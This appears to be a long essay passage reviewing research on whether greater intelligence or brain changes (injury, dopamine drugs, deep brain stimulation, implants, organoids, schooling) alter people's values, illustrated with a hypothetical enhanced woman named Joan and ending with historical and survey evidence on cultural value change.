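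*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain). The one exception was a small negative correlation with the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. These traits are not a direct measure of empathy, but this is the closest large body of evidence on whether very clever people have less of it, as some suspect.

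More intelligent people are somewhat better at reading feelings. A 2014 meta-analysis by Crystal Baker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and scores on a test that asks people to name an emotion from a photograph of someone's eyes. But a high score doesn't show that someone is kind, since Cynthia, the con artist with great emotional intelligence, would do very well on this test.

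### Religious belief

More intelligent people differ from others in some of their values, and they tend to be less religious. *The relation between intelligence and religiosity* (2013), by Miron Zuckerman and colleagues, pooled 63 studies and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and the strength of religious belief when children were excluded. *The Negative Intelligence–Religiosity Relation* (2019) covered 83 studies and more than 110,000 people, and found correlations between −0.20 and −0.23. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (2022), by Dürlinger and Pietschnig, pooled 89 studies of 201,457 people and found a correlation of −0.14, counting religious behaviour as well as belief.

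Hardly anyone disputes that more intelligent people tend to be less religious, but the link is weak and depends on what researchers measure. The newest meta-analysis, Dürlinger and Pietschnig's *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (2026), includes a survey of 12,686 young Americans first interviewed in 1979. In that survey, correlations between attendance at religious services and scores on ten ability tests ranged from −0.15 to 0.04. The correlation was most negative for knowledge of cars and workshops and slightly positive for mathematical knowledge. Men in the survey knew more about cars than women and attended services less often, which probably explains some of this difference.

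One proposed explanation of the general link is that abler people conform less to those around them. If so, Joan's treatment might weaken any belief she holds mainly because her friends share it. That could free her from a prejudice, but some people also keep their promises mainly because everyone around them does, and the treatment might make them less likely to keep them.

### Clever people and the other side

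The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak found that intelligence has very little to do with "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports your own opinion.

In one of Stanovich and West's experiments, American students read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and 78% wanted it banned from sale in the United States. Other students read the same statistics about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence were as biased as those below it. Stanovich and West also found myside bias on fifteen policy questions, and on none of them was it smaller in the higher-ability half of the sample. Most of these studies used university students, so there could still be a difference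 across the full range of ability.

More able people do better when someone explicitly tells them to set their opinions aside. They are capable of this but don't notice that they need to. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, also point out that scores on tests of rational thinking in general correlate positively with intelligence, so myside bias may be something of an exception. Joan would probably still benefit from a friend who can say "you're only arguing that because it's your side", even if the friend can't follow the argument.

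In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) made the more alarming claim that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. They gave people a table of results that is easy to misread. In a similar example from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without it and fell in 21. Gun control looks harmful if you compare 223 with 107, but crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it.

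When a table like this was about a skin treatment, people who were good with numbers read it much better than others. When it was about gun control, they tended to use their skill selectively to support the answer that suited their politics, so the most numerate people were the most polarised.

Researchers have since argued about whether this effect is real. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reported that participants were biased overall, but that the bias did not increase with numeracy. In an email that Gelman (2018) published in *Dan Kahan tells this story*, Kahan objected that the study differed from the original in size and in how widely its participants' numeracy and politics varied. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to meet such objections by using a representative sample of 2,355 Americans,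 about twice as many as in the original experiment. They checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the sample would be suitable.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side, and this gap was about the same regardless of how good they were with numbers. Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent replication, six failures and three mixed results. The count is disputed, because one of the listed failures is *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, in which Connor, Sullivan and colleagues say they reproduced the effect in 746 people.

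The large American study is the best evidence so far, and it suggests that greater ability makes people more accurate but doesn't change how biased they are. That is good news for an ordinary clever person, but Joan's bias would matter more because nobody else could check her reasoning after her treatment.

### Precocious children, forty years later

The best record of the lives of people near the top of the range of ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971. He gave children of about thirteen a test meant for university applicants, and his successors have followed more than 5,000 of those who did well.

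In 2014 David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on 1,650 people in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, who were then around fifty. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and together they held 681 patents. They were mostly satisfied with their lives. On average, the men cared more about income and were more willing to work long hours, while the women cared more about time for family and friends. Both considered family very important to a worthwhile life. A rarer group of 320, who had scored in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, were also very successful, and 44% had doctorates by age 38.

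Apart from their patents and doctorates, these people seem to live fairly ordinary lives. If extreme ability usually made people indifferent to others, some sign of it should have appeared by now. But the evidence comes mainly from what participants chose to say about themselves, and it would be stronger if researchers had also asked their spouses and neighbours.

The study is also one of the few to measure whether very able people keep their values. About 200 participants filled in the same questionnaire at thirteen and thirty-three on how much they cared about things such as knowledge, money, power, beauty, religion and helping others. Their early answers predicted the later ones only moderately well. But few people would expect a thirteen-year-old's priorities to last, and the participants' abilities hadn't suddenly changed in between.

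### People who remember nearly everything

Some people can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Aurora LePort and colleagues (2012) tested eleven people with this ability, called highly superior autobiographical memory. The eleven were far better than a comparison group at recalling dates and events from their own lives, but about the same on most standard laboratory memory tests. They also had more obsessive habits. It's unclear whether the memory causes the habits, or whether people who can't stop going over the past remember more of it.

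Their memories can also be wrong. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues (2013) gave twenty such people and 38 others standard tests that plant false memories. In one, participants read a list of related words and were later asked whether it had included a word that wasn't there. The people with superior memories formed false memories about as often as the others. Joan might be as wrong as anyone else about who started an old quarrel, but her accurate memory of the date and the weather would make her much harder to argue with.

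This kind of memory affects people's moods differently. Jill Price, the first person with this ability whom researchers described, calls it a burden. Memories come to her constantly and she can't control them, and the bad ones bring back the feelings she had at the time. The actress Marilu Henner, who has a similar memory, enjoys hers and has written a book about how others can improve theirs. Price's case gives some support to the earlier worry that better memory would make it harder for Joan to forgive an insult, but the effect would probably depend on Joan's temperament, and perhaps on how many insults she had received.

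The most famous case is less encouraging. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whom he called S., for about thirty years from the 1920s. S. could repeat long lists of words many years after hearing them once. He turned almost everything into vivid images, and he struggled to follow a simple story because every word called up a picture. He also had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing. Luria describes him drifting through dozens of jobs, waiting for something great to happen, and seeing even his wife and son as if through a haze.

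Luria presents this as the effect of such a memory on personality, but he couldn't know what S. would have been like without it. The writer Reed Johnson, who later traced S.'s relatives, found that S. practised for hours before his stage performances, so his recall took more effort than Luria's book suggests. S.'s trouble seems to have come at least partly from his imagery, so a treatment that improved Joan's memory without flooding her with pictures might not cause it. Her clinic should still test whether she can follow a story and recognise her friends, as well as how much she remembers.

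### Seven standard deviations

Suppose a good trait such as patience has a correlation of 0.2 with intelligence. If the relationship is a straight line, the prediction works as it did for genetic correlations, and people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence should on average be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 standard deviations more patient than the rest of us. The typical one would be more patient than about 92% of people. If the correlation were −0.2, the typical one would be less patient than about 92%. Even with the positive correlation, about one in thirteen people at that level of intelligence would be less patient than average.

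| Standard deviations above average in intelligence | Predicted shift | Predicted shift if half the link is due to family background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

As with the polygenic scores, the line runs well past the data, which end near four standard deviations and are already thin there.

Small uncertainties also grow as the extrapolation gets longer. In the rough calculation for Swedish men, using the coefficient for brothers instead of the one for all men changes the predicted rate of convictions for violence by a factor of only one and a half at one standard deviation. At seven standard deviations, the coefficient for all men predicts that one man in 55,000 would have a conviction, while the coefficient for brothers predicts about one in 600.

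People who favour the genetic route can reply that seven standard deviations is less exotic than it sounds. Suppose 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence equally and independently, and the average person has the helpful version of 5,000. The standard deviation is then 50 variants, so someone at four standard deviations has 5,200 helpful versions and someone at seven has 5,350. It would be strange if the first person were sane and decent but another 150 ordinary variants made the second dangerous. This is a reasonable argument about a child born that way, since her brain would develop as human brains usually do, but it doesn't apply to electrodes or transplanted neurons in a middle-aged nurse.

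A more basic problem is that all these correlations compare different people. A clever child has decades to get used to her ability and learn how to get on with slower people, and she does this while adults can still stop her. Her ability may also make her kinder indirectly, for instance by getting her a good job and a calm life, which Joan may already have. Nobody in these studies became far more intelligent in a single year after forty years of ordinary ability.

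## How values change when a person's brain changes

To learn what happens to a person's values when they become smarter, we need people who have changed and a record of what they valued before. Nearly everyone changes to some extent, because brains develop through adolescence and school raises test scores. Injuries, drugs and electrodes can cause more drastic changes.

### Growing up and growing older

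Researchers who track values mostly use questionnaires based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the theory's four broad groups of values. Conservation, the opposite of openness to change, covers security, tradition and conformity. Self-transcendence covers care for other people and for nature, and its opposite, self-enhancement, covers power and achievement.

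Researchers usually measure stability by correlating people's scores on one occasion with their scores a few years later. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else.

Teenagers' values are fairly unsettled. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 465 students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of fifteen and eighteen. The correlation between students' scores at the start and end of the three years ranged from 0.30 for being free to choose one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules. Compared with their other values, the students came to care more about dominating others and protecting nature, and less about pleasure, excitement and the people close to them.

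Young adults' values change less than teenagers' do. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. Their earlier and later value scores had an average correlation of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 and found their values highly stable over three years, except that women's conservation values became less stable after fifty. Some of the difference between teenagers and adults may come from the questionnaires. The one for teenagers measured nineteen narrow values instead of ten broader ones, and narrow scores contain more random error.

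Random error also makes it hard to say how far a person's values drift over a lifetime. If a four-year correlation of 0.77 fell short of 1 only because of real change, and the same change happened every four years, the correlation over twenty years would be 0.77^5, or about 0.27, and most people's values would end up far from where they started. But if random error alone would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.85, the true four-year correlation would be 0.77/0.85, or about 0.91, and the twenty-year correlation would be about 0.61. Only long studies can settle this, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that there are very few.

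Smallenbroek and colleagues analyzed two German surveys, one covering peace activists over 18 years and the other covering the general population over 26. They found that all four groups of values kept changing until about age forty. On average, people came to care more about others and about tradition, and less about power and success. Joan's friends would presumably welcome that change.

According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Schwartz attributes value change in adults to large events such as wars, to physical decline, and to personal milestones such as marriage or retirement. Conflict between a person's values may also contribute. *Value incoherence precedes value change*, a study of thirteen samples of children and adolescents, reports that values that fit together badly tend to change afterwards. If the same is true of adults, Joan's loyalty to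 her friends and her equal concern for every child are among the values likely to change, because she has not resolved the conflict between them.

Joan's clinic can use these studies as a baseline. If her answers change as much in the year after treatment as a typical adult's do in eight, something other than ordinary ageing is probably responsible. But the studies can't show whether greater ability causes values to change. A teenager's brain becomes more capable while she is also falling in love, leaving school and arguing with her parents, and these experiences could change her values too.

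### What a year of school does

Schooling is the best-tested way of raising intelligence scores in ordinary people. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies with 615,812 participants. More intelligent children also stay in school longer, so researchers needed a way to separate the effect of schooling from differences in intelligence that already existed.

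| How the studies did it | Gain in IQ points for a year of school |
|---|---|
| Compared people who had scored alike in childhood but studied for different lengths of time | 1.2 |
| Used changes in the law that made some children stay at school longer | 2.1 |
| Compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last figure is the least useful here. It comes from children of about ten, many of the tests covered things that schools teach directly, and nobody had checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. The other two kinds of study found effects that lasted into old age.

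A higher intelligence test score could mean that someone's brain works better in general or only that they have learned some useful skills. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tried to distinguish these explanations in 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at eleven and took ten tests at about seventy. If school improves general ability, it should raise all ten scores, especially those that depend most on general ability. The statistical model that fitted best linked schooling separately to seven of the tests, but not to general ability. In that model, schooling was most strongly linked to remembering a story and was not linked to repeating digits backwards.

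*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that even the small estimated gain in test scores from higher education may come partly or wholly from random error in childhood tests. Because of this error, some children are brighter than their scores suggest. Those children tend to study for longer and also to score higher later, which looks like an effect of studying.

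School also leaves no mark on the brain that an ordinary scan can show. In 1972 Britain raised the school leaving age from fifteen to sixteen, so children born on 1 September 1957 had to stay a year longer than children born the day before. In *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, Judd and Kievit (2025) looked for a jump at that birth date in brain scans taken in late middle age. They found none in overall brain volume, in the thickness or area of the cortex, or in any smaller region they examined. For the six overall measures, the results were about 12 to 18 times as likely if the extra year had no effect as if it had one. The test is weaker than it sounds, because only about a tenth of the people scanned would have left at fifteen under the old law, and these scans wouldn't show a change in connections between individual cells. Even so, schooling looks much more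 like learning than like a change in the brain's structure.

More schooling did little for people's generosity either. Between 1949 and 1962, Swedish municipalities introduced a new kind of school one after another. It added a year or two of compulsory education, and its curriculum was meant to produce democratic, public-spirited adults. In *Does Education Foster Civic-Minded Citizens?*, Almén, Elinder and colleagues (2025) used official records for 1.2 million people to compare the first children to attend the new schools with those who just missed them. The reform had no positive effect on whether people voted, gave to charity or donated blood, although *Education, Cognition and Health* found that it did raise children's skills.

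The reform added only about 0.3 years of schooling on average, because many children would have stayed in school anyway. At two IQ points per year of schooling, that is a gain of about 0.6 points. We wouldn't expect so small a gain to change a person's character, so the result doesn't show that people can gain ability without becoming better or worse.

Attitudes to immigrants may be more responsive to schooling. *Wish You Were Here?* (2015) found that Europeans whom these reforms kept in school for longer felt more positive about immigrants, and Almén and colleagues cite a later study with a similar result. But a reform in Norway that added two compulsory years had no detectable effect. Where attitudes did change, the cause may be what students were taught rather than any gain in intelligence, because the reforms often also changed the curriculum. We can therefore learn little about Joan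 from schooling, because the cognitive gains are small, may be limited to particular skills, and come with new information and new friends.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries sometimes change what a person wants while leaving intelligence almost untouched. The most relevant region is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, above the eyes.

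In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR. He had been a successful accountant, a husband and an example to his younger siblings. At 35 he had a tumour removed, and the operation destroyed much of this region on both sides. He recovered well, and his IQ afterwards was around 130. But he put his savings into a business with a partner people had warned him about and went bankrupt. He lost several jobs because he couldn't organise his day, and his marriage of seventeen years ended. He then married someone his family disapproved of and soon divorced again. When researchers later gave him imaginary social and moral problems, he solved them well.

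Damasio proposed that this region connects the thought of an outcome with the feeling it would produce. When most people consider cheating a friend, they feel a small, unpleasant warning before they work out the consequences. Patients with damage here can describe the consequences but don't get the warning. In a card game where some packs pay well at first but lose money in the end, healthy players begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad pack. These patients don't, and many keep choosing the bad packs. Other researchers have questioned whether the sweating guides people's choices or just accompanies them, but hardly anyone disputes that the patients choose badly.

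Damage early in life seems to be worse. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson et al., 1999) describes two young adults, a woman who was run over by a vehicle at fifteen months old and a man who had a tumour removed at three months. Both stole, lied constantly, had no lasting friendships, became parents young and took little interest in their children. They showed no guilt, and punishment did not change their behaviour. Both had roughly normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings had no such problems.

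Unlike EVR, the two patients injured in childhood also reasoned about moral problems like young children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. An adult who loses this region can still draw on decades of moral education, but these patients had apparently never been able to learn from other people's disapproval. Two patients is a small sample, and other misfortunes could have affected them, but later work on a slightly larger group with childhood damage suggested the same.

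The damage also changes some moral judgements. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave fifty scenarios to six patients whose damage to the region occurred in adulthood and affected both sides of the brain, twelve patients with damage elsewhere, and twelve healthy people. In one scenario, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of hidden villagers unless you smother your own crying baby. The six patients were more likely to approve of such acts than the other two groups. They gave the usual answers when the harmful act was plainly selfish, such as abandoning a baby because it was a burden, or when the dilemma didn't involve hurting somebody directly.

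So they still cared about right and wrong. They considered how many lives were at stake, but felt less of the horror that holds most people back. The injury hadn't made them calm reasoners, though. In a separate study, Koenigs and Tranel found that such patients were unusually likely to turn down a small share of some money because the offer was unfair, even though refusing left them with nothing.

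Joan's friends should fear that she will become roughly like EVR, because any interview would have reassured them. She could pass an intelligence test, give excellent answers about the duties of a guardian, and still lose the children's money within a year. They would learn more by watching how she makes decisions that require her to give something up.

### Drugs that change what people want

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose the cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation. Drugs called dopamine agonists act on the same receptors as dopamine and relieve stiffness and slowness, but some patients who take them develop new desires that are expensive to satisfy.

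The DOMINION study, led by Daniel Weintraub (2010), assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and for binge eating. At least one of these affected 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist, compared with 6.9% of the others. If the groups were otherwise alike, this would mean the drugs caused about ten extra cases per hundred patients. However, the study assessed each patient only once, and patients on agonists tend to be younger, which itself raises the risk. Weintraub's group still found the link after adjusting for such differences.

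Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 French patients for up to five years. About 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed one of these problems in that time, compared with about 12% of those who hadn't. The problems tended to fade after patients stopped the drug. People who take agonists for restless legs have developed the same problems, so Parkinson's disease can't be the whole explanation.

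One proposed mechanism is that a dose high enough to restore movement is too high for the neighbouring circuits that make things seem worth pursuing, because Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine in the movement circuits first and leaves more in these neighbours. The drugs may also interfere with learning. Dopamine normally dips when something turns out worse than expected, which teaches us not to do it again, but a drug that constantly stimulates the receptors can hide the dip. In an experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues (2007), patients on dopamine medication were worse at learning from choices that turned out badly, which could lead a gambler to keep playing despite his losses.

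These patients' values may not have changed. Many are ashamed of the gambling and hide it from their families, which suggests that they still care about the same things as before but now also have a craving they can't control. They would probably be glad to lose the craving. In the terms used for Joan, they may have kept their values but stopped being safe, at least for people who share their finances.

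This case resembles enhancement more than brain damage does, because the drug adds something. It restores one ability but changes motives as a side effect, because the circuits for both use the same chemical. A treatment that improved Joan's memory by increasing some signal throughout her brain could go wrong in the same way. Researchers have also given healthy volunteers drugs, but to try to make them behave better rather than to restore an ability.

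### A patient and her electrode

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with severe chronic pain. Surgeons had placed an electrode in her right thalamus, in an area that passes sensations from the body to the cortex, and she could control the current herself. She soon noticed that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations.

She began to use the device all day, neglecting to wash and ignoring her family. The finger she used on the dial developed an ulcer. She tampered with the device to get more current, although strong stimulation sometimes made her heart race. At times she begged her family to keep the control away from her, then soon demanded it back.

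Current spreads from an electrode, so it probably reached circuits near the target. In animals, and probably in people, the brain systems for seeking something are partly separate from those for enjoying it. Stimulating the seeking systems directly can keep a person pressing long after the pleasure has stopped being worth what they give up for it. Ordinary pleasures tend to limit themselves because we get full or tired, but an electrode delivers the same stimulation with every press.

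*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* uses the woman with the electrode, whom it wrongly describes as epileptic, as an example of a trap that a mind able to alter itself can fall into. The essay predicts that most such traps would be disabling, and therefore not very dangerous to others. This fits her case, since she was in no condition to seize power. The essay treats changes that leave a person fully capable, such as caring less about people outside their own group, as a greater concern. People like EVR and the gamblers fall between these two cases, because they functioned well enough for their families to leave them in charge of money.

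When she asked her family to take the control away, they agreed to help, but an hour later she was arguing with them to get it back. Her conflicting requests show how hard it is to decide which version of a person to obey. If Joan can adjust her own brain, her friends may need to agree beforehand which of her instructions will count.

### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes in the middle of the brain and a battery-powered generator in the chest. Surgeons have implanted these systems in well over a hundred thousand people, most of them with Parkinson's disease. Doctors can switch the current on and off, so they can compare the same person in both states within a day, which they can't do with a brain injury.

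Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) reported on a Dutch man of 62 whose brain stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He ran up large debts and got into trouble with the people around him. Turning the stimulator off ended the mania but left him so disabled that he had to stay in bed, and no setting in between relieved the Parkinson's without causing mania. While it was off, his doctors judged him competent to decide and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who began listening almost exclusively to Johnny Cash some months after his stimulator was implanted. When its battery ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before.

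Other patients feel estranged from themselves. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery. Nearly all could move much better afterwards, but about two-thirds said they no longer felt like themselves, and one compared herself to an electronic doll. Many also had trouble in their marriages. In some couples, a partner who had been a carer for years no longer had a role, and in others, the patient left the partner once well enough to do so.

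Philosophers wrote a great deal about such cases. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed this literature and argued that it claimed far more than the evidence supported. Most of it relied on a small number of case reports and interviews, which other papers cited repeatedly as if the effect were established. Even when a patient's personality did change, the stimulation might not be the cause. Parkinson's disease changes personality by itself. Doctors usually reduce the dopamine drugs after surgery, which can leave people apathetic, and someone who suddenly recovers after fifteen years of illness has a lot to adjust to. Gilbert did not dismiss patients' accounts, and had himself published interviews with people who felt estranged after the operation.

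Robyn Bluhm and Laura Cabrera replied in *It's Not Just Counting that Counts* (2021) that counting studies can't settle the question. Jonathan Pugh pointed out that people in the debate were using the word "personality" to cover too many different things. A patient may care less whether he scores higher for extraversion than whether he still loves his wife, and a standard questionnaire could miss a change in that love. Both replies seem right, but neither shows how common such changes are.

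Prospective studies, which test people before and after the operation, give a partial answer. In a randomised trial by Karsten Witt and colleagues (2008), 60 patients had surgery and 63 continued with drugs alone. After six months, the surgical group's overall thinking ability had not declined, but they had become slower at tasks such as listing words. Uyen Pham and colleagues (2015) gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and three months after. The patients rated themselves as somewhat less persistent but no more impulsive, while their relatives said they had become more likely to act without thinking. In a study by Catharine Lewis and colleagues (2015), 22% of the 27 patients and 44% of their carers thought the patient's personality had changed after a year.

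Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets the subthalamic nucleus, which helps to delay action when two options are hard to choose between. Stimulation could plausibly make patients more impulsive by interfering with this delay. In an experiment by Frank and colleagues, people normally slowed down when a choice was difficult, but patients with the stimulator on sped up.

So the current probably does make some people more impulsive, usually mildly, and the dramatic cases seem to be rare. None of this is much like losing one's values. It matters more for Joan that relatives noticed changes that patients missed, because a clinic that relied on her own account could miss them too. Still, relatives expect changes after brain surgery and may see them where there are none, and neither study had a comparison group whose relatives expected a change that didn't happen.

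### What implants and grafts can do now

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and uses it to control a machine. People with paralysis have used one to move a cursor, play chess, operate a robotic arm and speak. In a 2024 study by Nicholas Card and colleagues, a man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease tried to say words, and a computer turned the signals from 256 electrodes into speech with up to about 97% accuracy. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device in a patient in January 2024 and had reported about twenty recipients by early 2026. The device has about a thousand electrodes, and tsvibt thinks a large gain in problem-solving would need about a million.

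These devices mostly carry information out of the brain. They restore abilities that most people have, and nobody has become better at mathematics because of one. The nearest thing to an enhancement is an experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. The researchers recorded the patterns of activity that went with successful remembering, then played each person's pattern back while they studied new pictures. The participants' memory scores improved by about a third, but the gain lasted only for the session, and they had poor memories to begin with.

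Trials of these implants measure safety and how well the device works. No published trial appears to have given people a values questionnaire before and after. Personality comes up mostly in interviews, which are few. Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them of seizures. One woman became so confident with it that she felt it was part of her. When the company ran out of money, surgeons removed the device, and she grieved for the person she had been with it. Joan's treatment might also need a company to maintain it, so someone should find out beforehand how she would change if the company failed.

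Another idea is to add brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares adding organoids, a machine, or both. In this model, a machine can increase a person's processing power without limit, but she can't properly consent to decisions that her own brain can't follow. Added tissue counts as part of her brain, which solves the consent problem but puts her identity at risk. Combining the two requires less tissue than adding organoids alone for the same total gain, so it poses less risk to her identity.

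Kitamura's reasoning is valid, but it assumes its conclusion. Kitamura assumes that the risk to identity grows with the size of the organoid and that a machine poses no such risk. The second assumption seems wrong, since a few small metal electrodes made some patients with deep brain stimulators feel like strangers to themselves.

Experiments with transplanted brain tissue are at an early stage. In 2022 Omer Revah and colleagues transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The human cells connected to the rats' own, and the researchers could train a rat to lick for water when they stimulated the graft with light, so foreign tissue can influence what an animal seeks. In people, surgeons have transplanted dopamine-producing cells grown from stem cells to treat Parkinson's disease. In an American trial reported in 2025, the grafts had caused no serious harm to the first twelve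 patients. These grafts replace lost cells, and nobody has yet tried to add cortex to a healthy person.

### From repair to enhancement

EVR's motives changed while his intellect stayed high, but a person can also lose an ability and keep their personality. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could form almost no new memories of events for the rest of his life, but people who knew him found his personality much the same, and his IQ was slightly higher than before. So at least some abilities and some motives depend on different parts of the brain, and it should be possible in principle to improve one without disturbing the other.

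This is only modestly reassuring. Removing a car's brakes shows that they are separate from the engine, but it doesn't show whether they would hold with an engine ten times as powerful. The gamblers and the woman with the electrode did have something added to their brains, but they were ill, and their doctors were trying to treat stiffness and pain.

The published cases are also a biased sample, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who becomes obsessed with Johnny Cash than one whose tastes stay the same. The surveys of Parkinson's patients avoid this problem, and they show that most people who take the drugs or have the operation don't become dangerous. But the DOMINION study found that about one in six patients on an agonist had a compulsion, and doctors had already been prescribing these drugs for years. Pramipexole, one of the most widely used, went on sale in the United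 States in 1997, and it was 2003 before Erika Driver-Dunckley and colleagues published a series of patients who had become compulsive gamblers, most of them while taking it. The original trials had measured how well patients could move and hadn't checked for compulsive gambling.

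## Cultural change compared with change in mental capacity

Injuries, drugs and implants show how changes to the brain can affect a person's values, but values have also changed greatly through history while brains stayed much the same. If Joan had lived in Bristol in 1750, with the brain she has now, she would probably have thought slavery was sad but kept putting slave-grown sugar in her tea, though her grandchildren might have refused it.

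### How Britain turned against slavery

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains why a movement against the slave trade formed in Britain in the late 1780s and not earlier. The trade was flourishing at the time, so falling profits don't explain the movement. People had also recognized the trade's cruelty before then. Many who learned about it earlier in the century were horrified, but went on with their lives. Brown compares them to people today who know that killing animals for food is cruel and unnecessary but eat meat anyway.

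The change was political. Nearly everyone with power in the British Empire gained from slavery, so they had little reason to bring it up. When the American colonies rebelled, the colonists blamed slavery on British merchants, and the British blamed it on American planters. Neither side did much about it at first, but people were now arguing about something they had preferred not to discuss. The Quakers, a small Christian group, then organised much of the campaign against slavery. Many had owned slaves, but they disliked violence, felt uneasy about wealth, and had no official doctrine that could silence dissenters. They made giving up slaves a test of being a good Quaker before they took the cause to anyone else.

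In 1787, campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade. According to HistPhil (2023), a blog about the history of philanthropy, Parliament then received a large number of petitions, and people of different classes and religions boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution held the movement back for some years, but Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Most abolitionists expected slavery itself to decline after that. When it didn't, they pressed for kinder treatment, then for gradual emancipation and finally for immediate emancipation, and Parliament abolished slavery in 1833. The change in values was still only partial. Brown points out that hardly any abolitionist asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all of them still believed in racial inferiority.

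The change also happened within individuals. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships as a young man. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes him as deeply religious but untroubled by the work. Although he knew from commanding slave ships what happened on them, he came to look back on the work with horror only later in life, when the abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

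Newton's change of heart might never have happened if he had lived at another time. Brown argues that abolition wasn't inevitable, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him for its podcast. Many civilisations kept slaves, and people sometimes questioned the practice, but a lasting campaign to ban slavery began only once. If every advanced society were bound to reject slavery, we'd expect several such campaigns to have started independently. This is a good argument about the centuries before 1787, but a weaker one about what would have happened later, because the British campaign spread so widely that no other could start independently.

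### Forty years of survey answers

People in many countries have answered the same World Values Survey questions since 1981. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to test whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them for each country, and measured how far apart the averages were. The countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

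Australia and Pakistan show how this can happen.

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest survey | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who named obedience as an important quality in a child | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Average rating of divorce, from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Countries diverged most over homosexuality, where the spread between them grew by 141%. But the big changes were in a few questions about personal freedom, and most had happened by the fifth of the seven rounds. Across all 40 questions, the spread grew by only about 0.004 per round, or 0.024 from the first round to the last.

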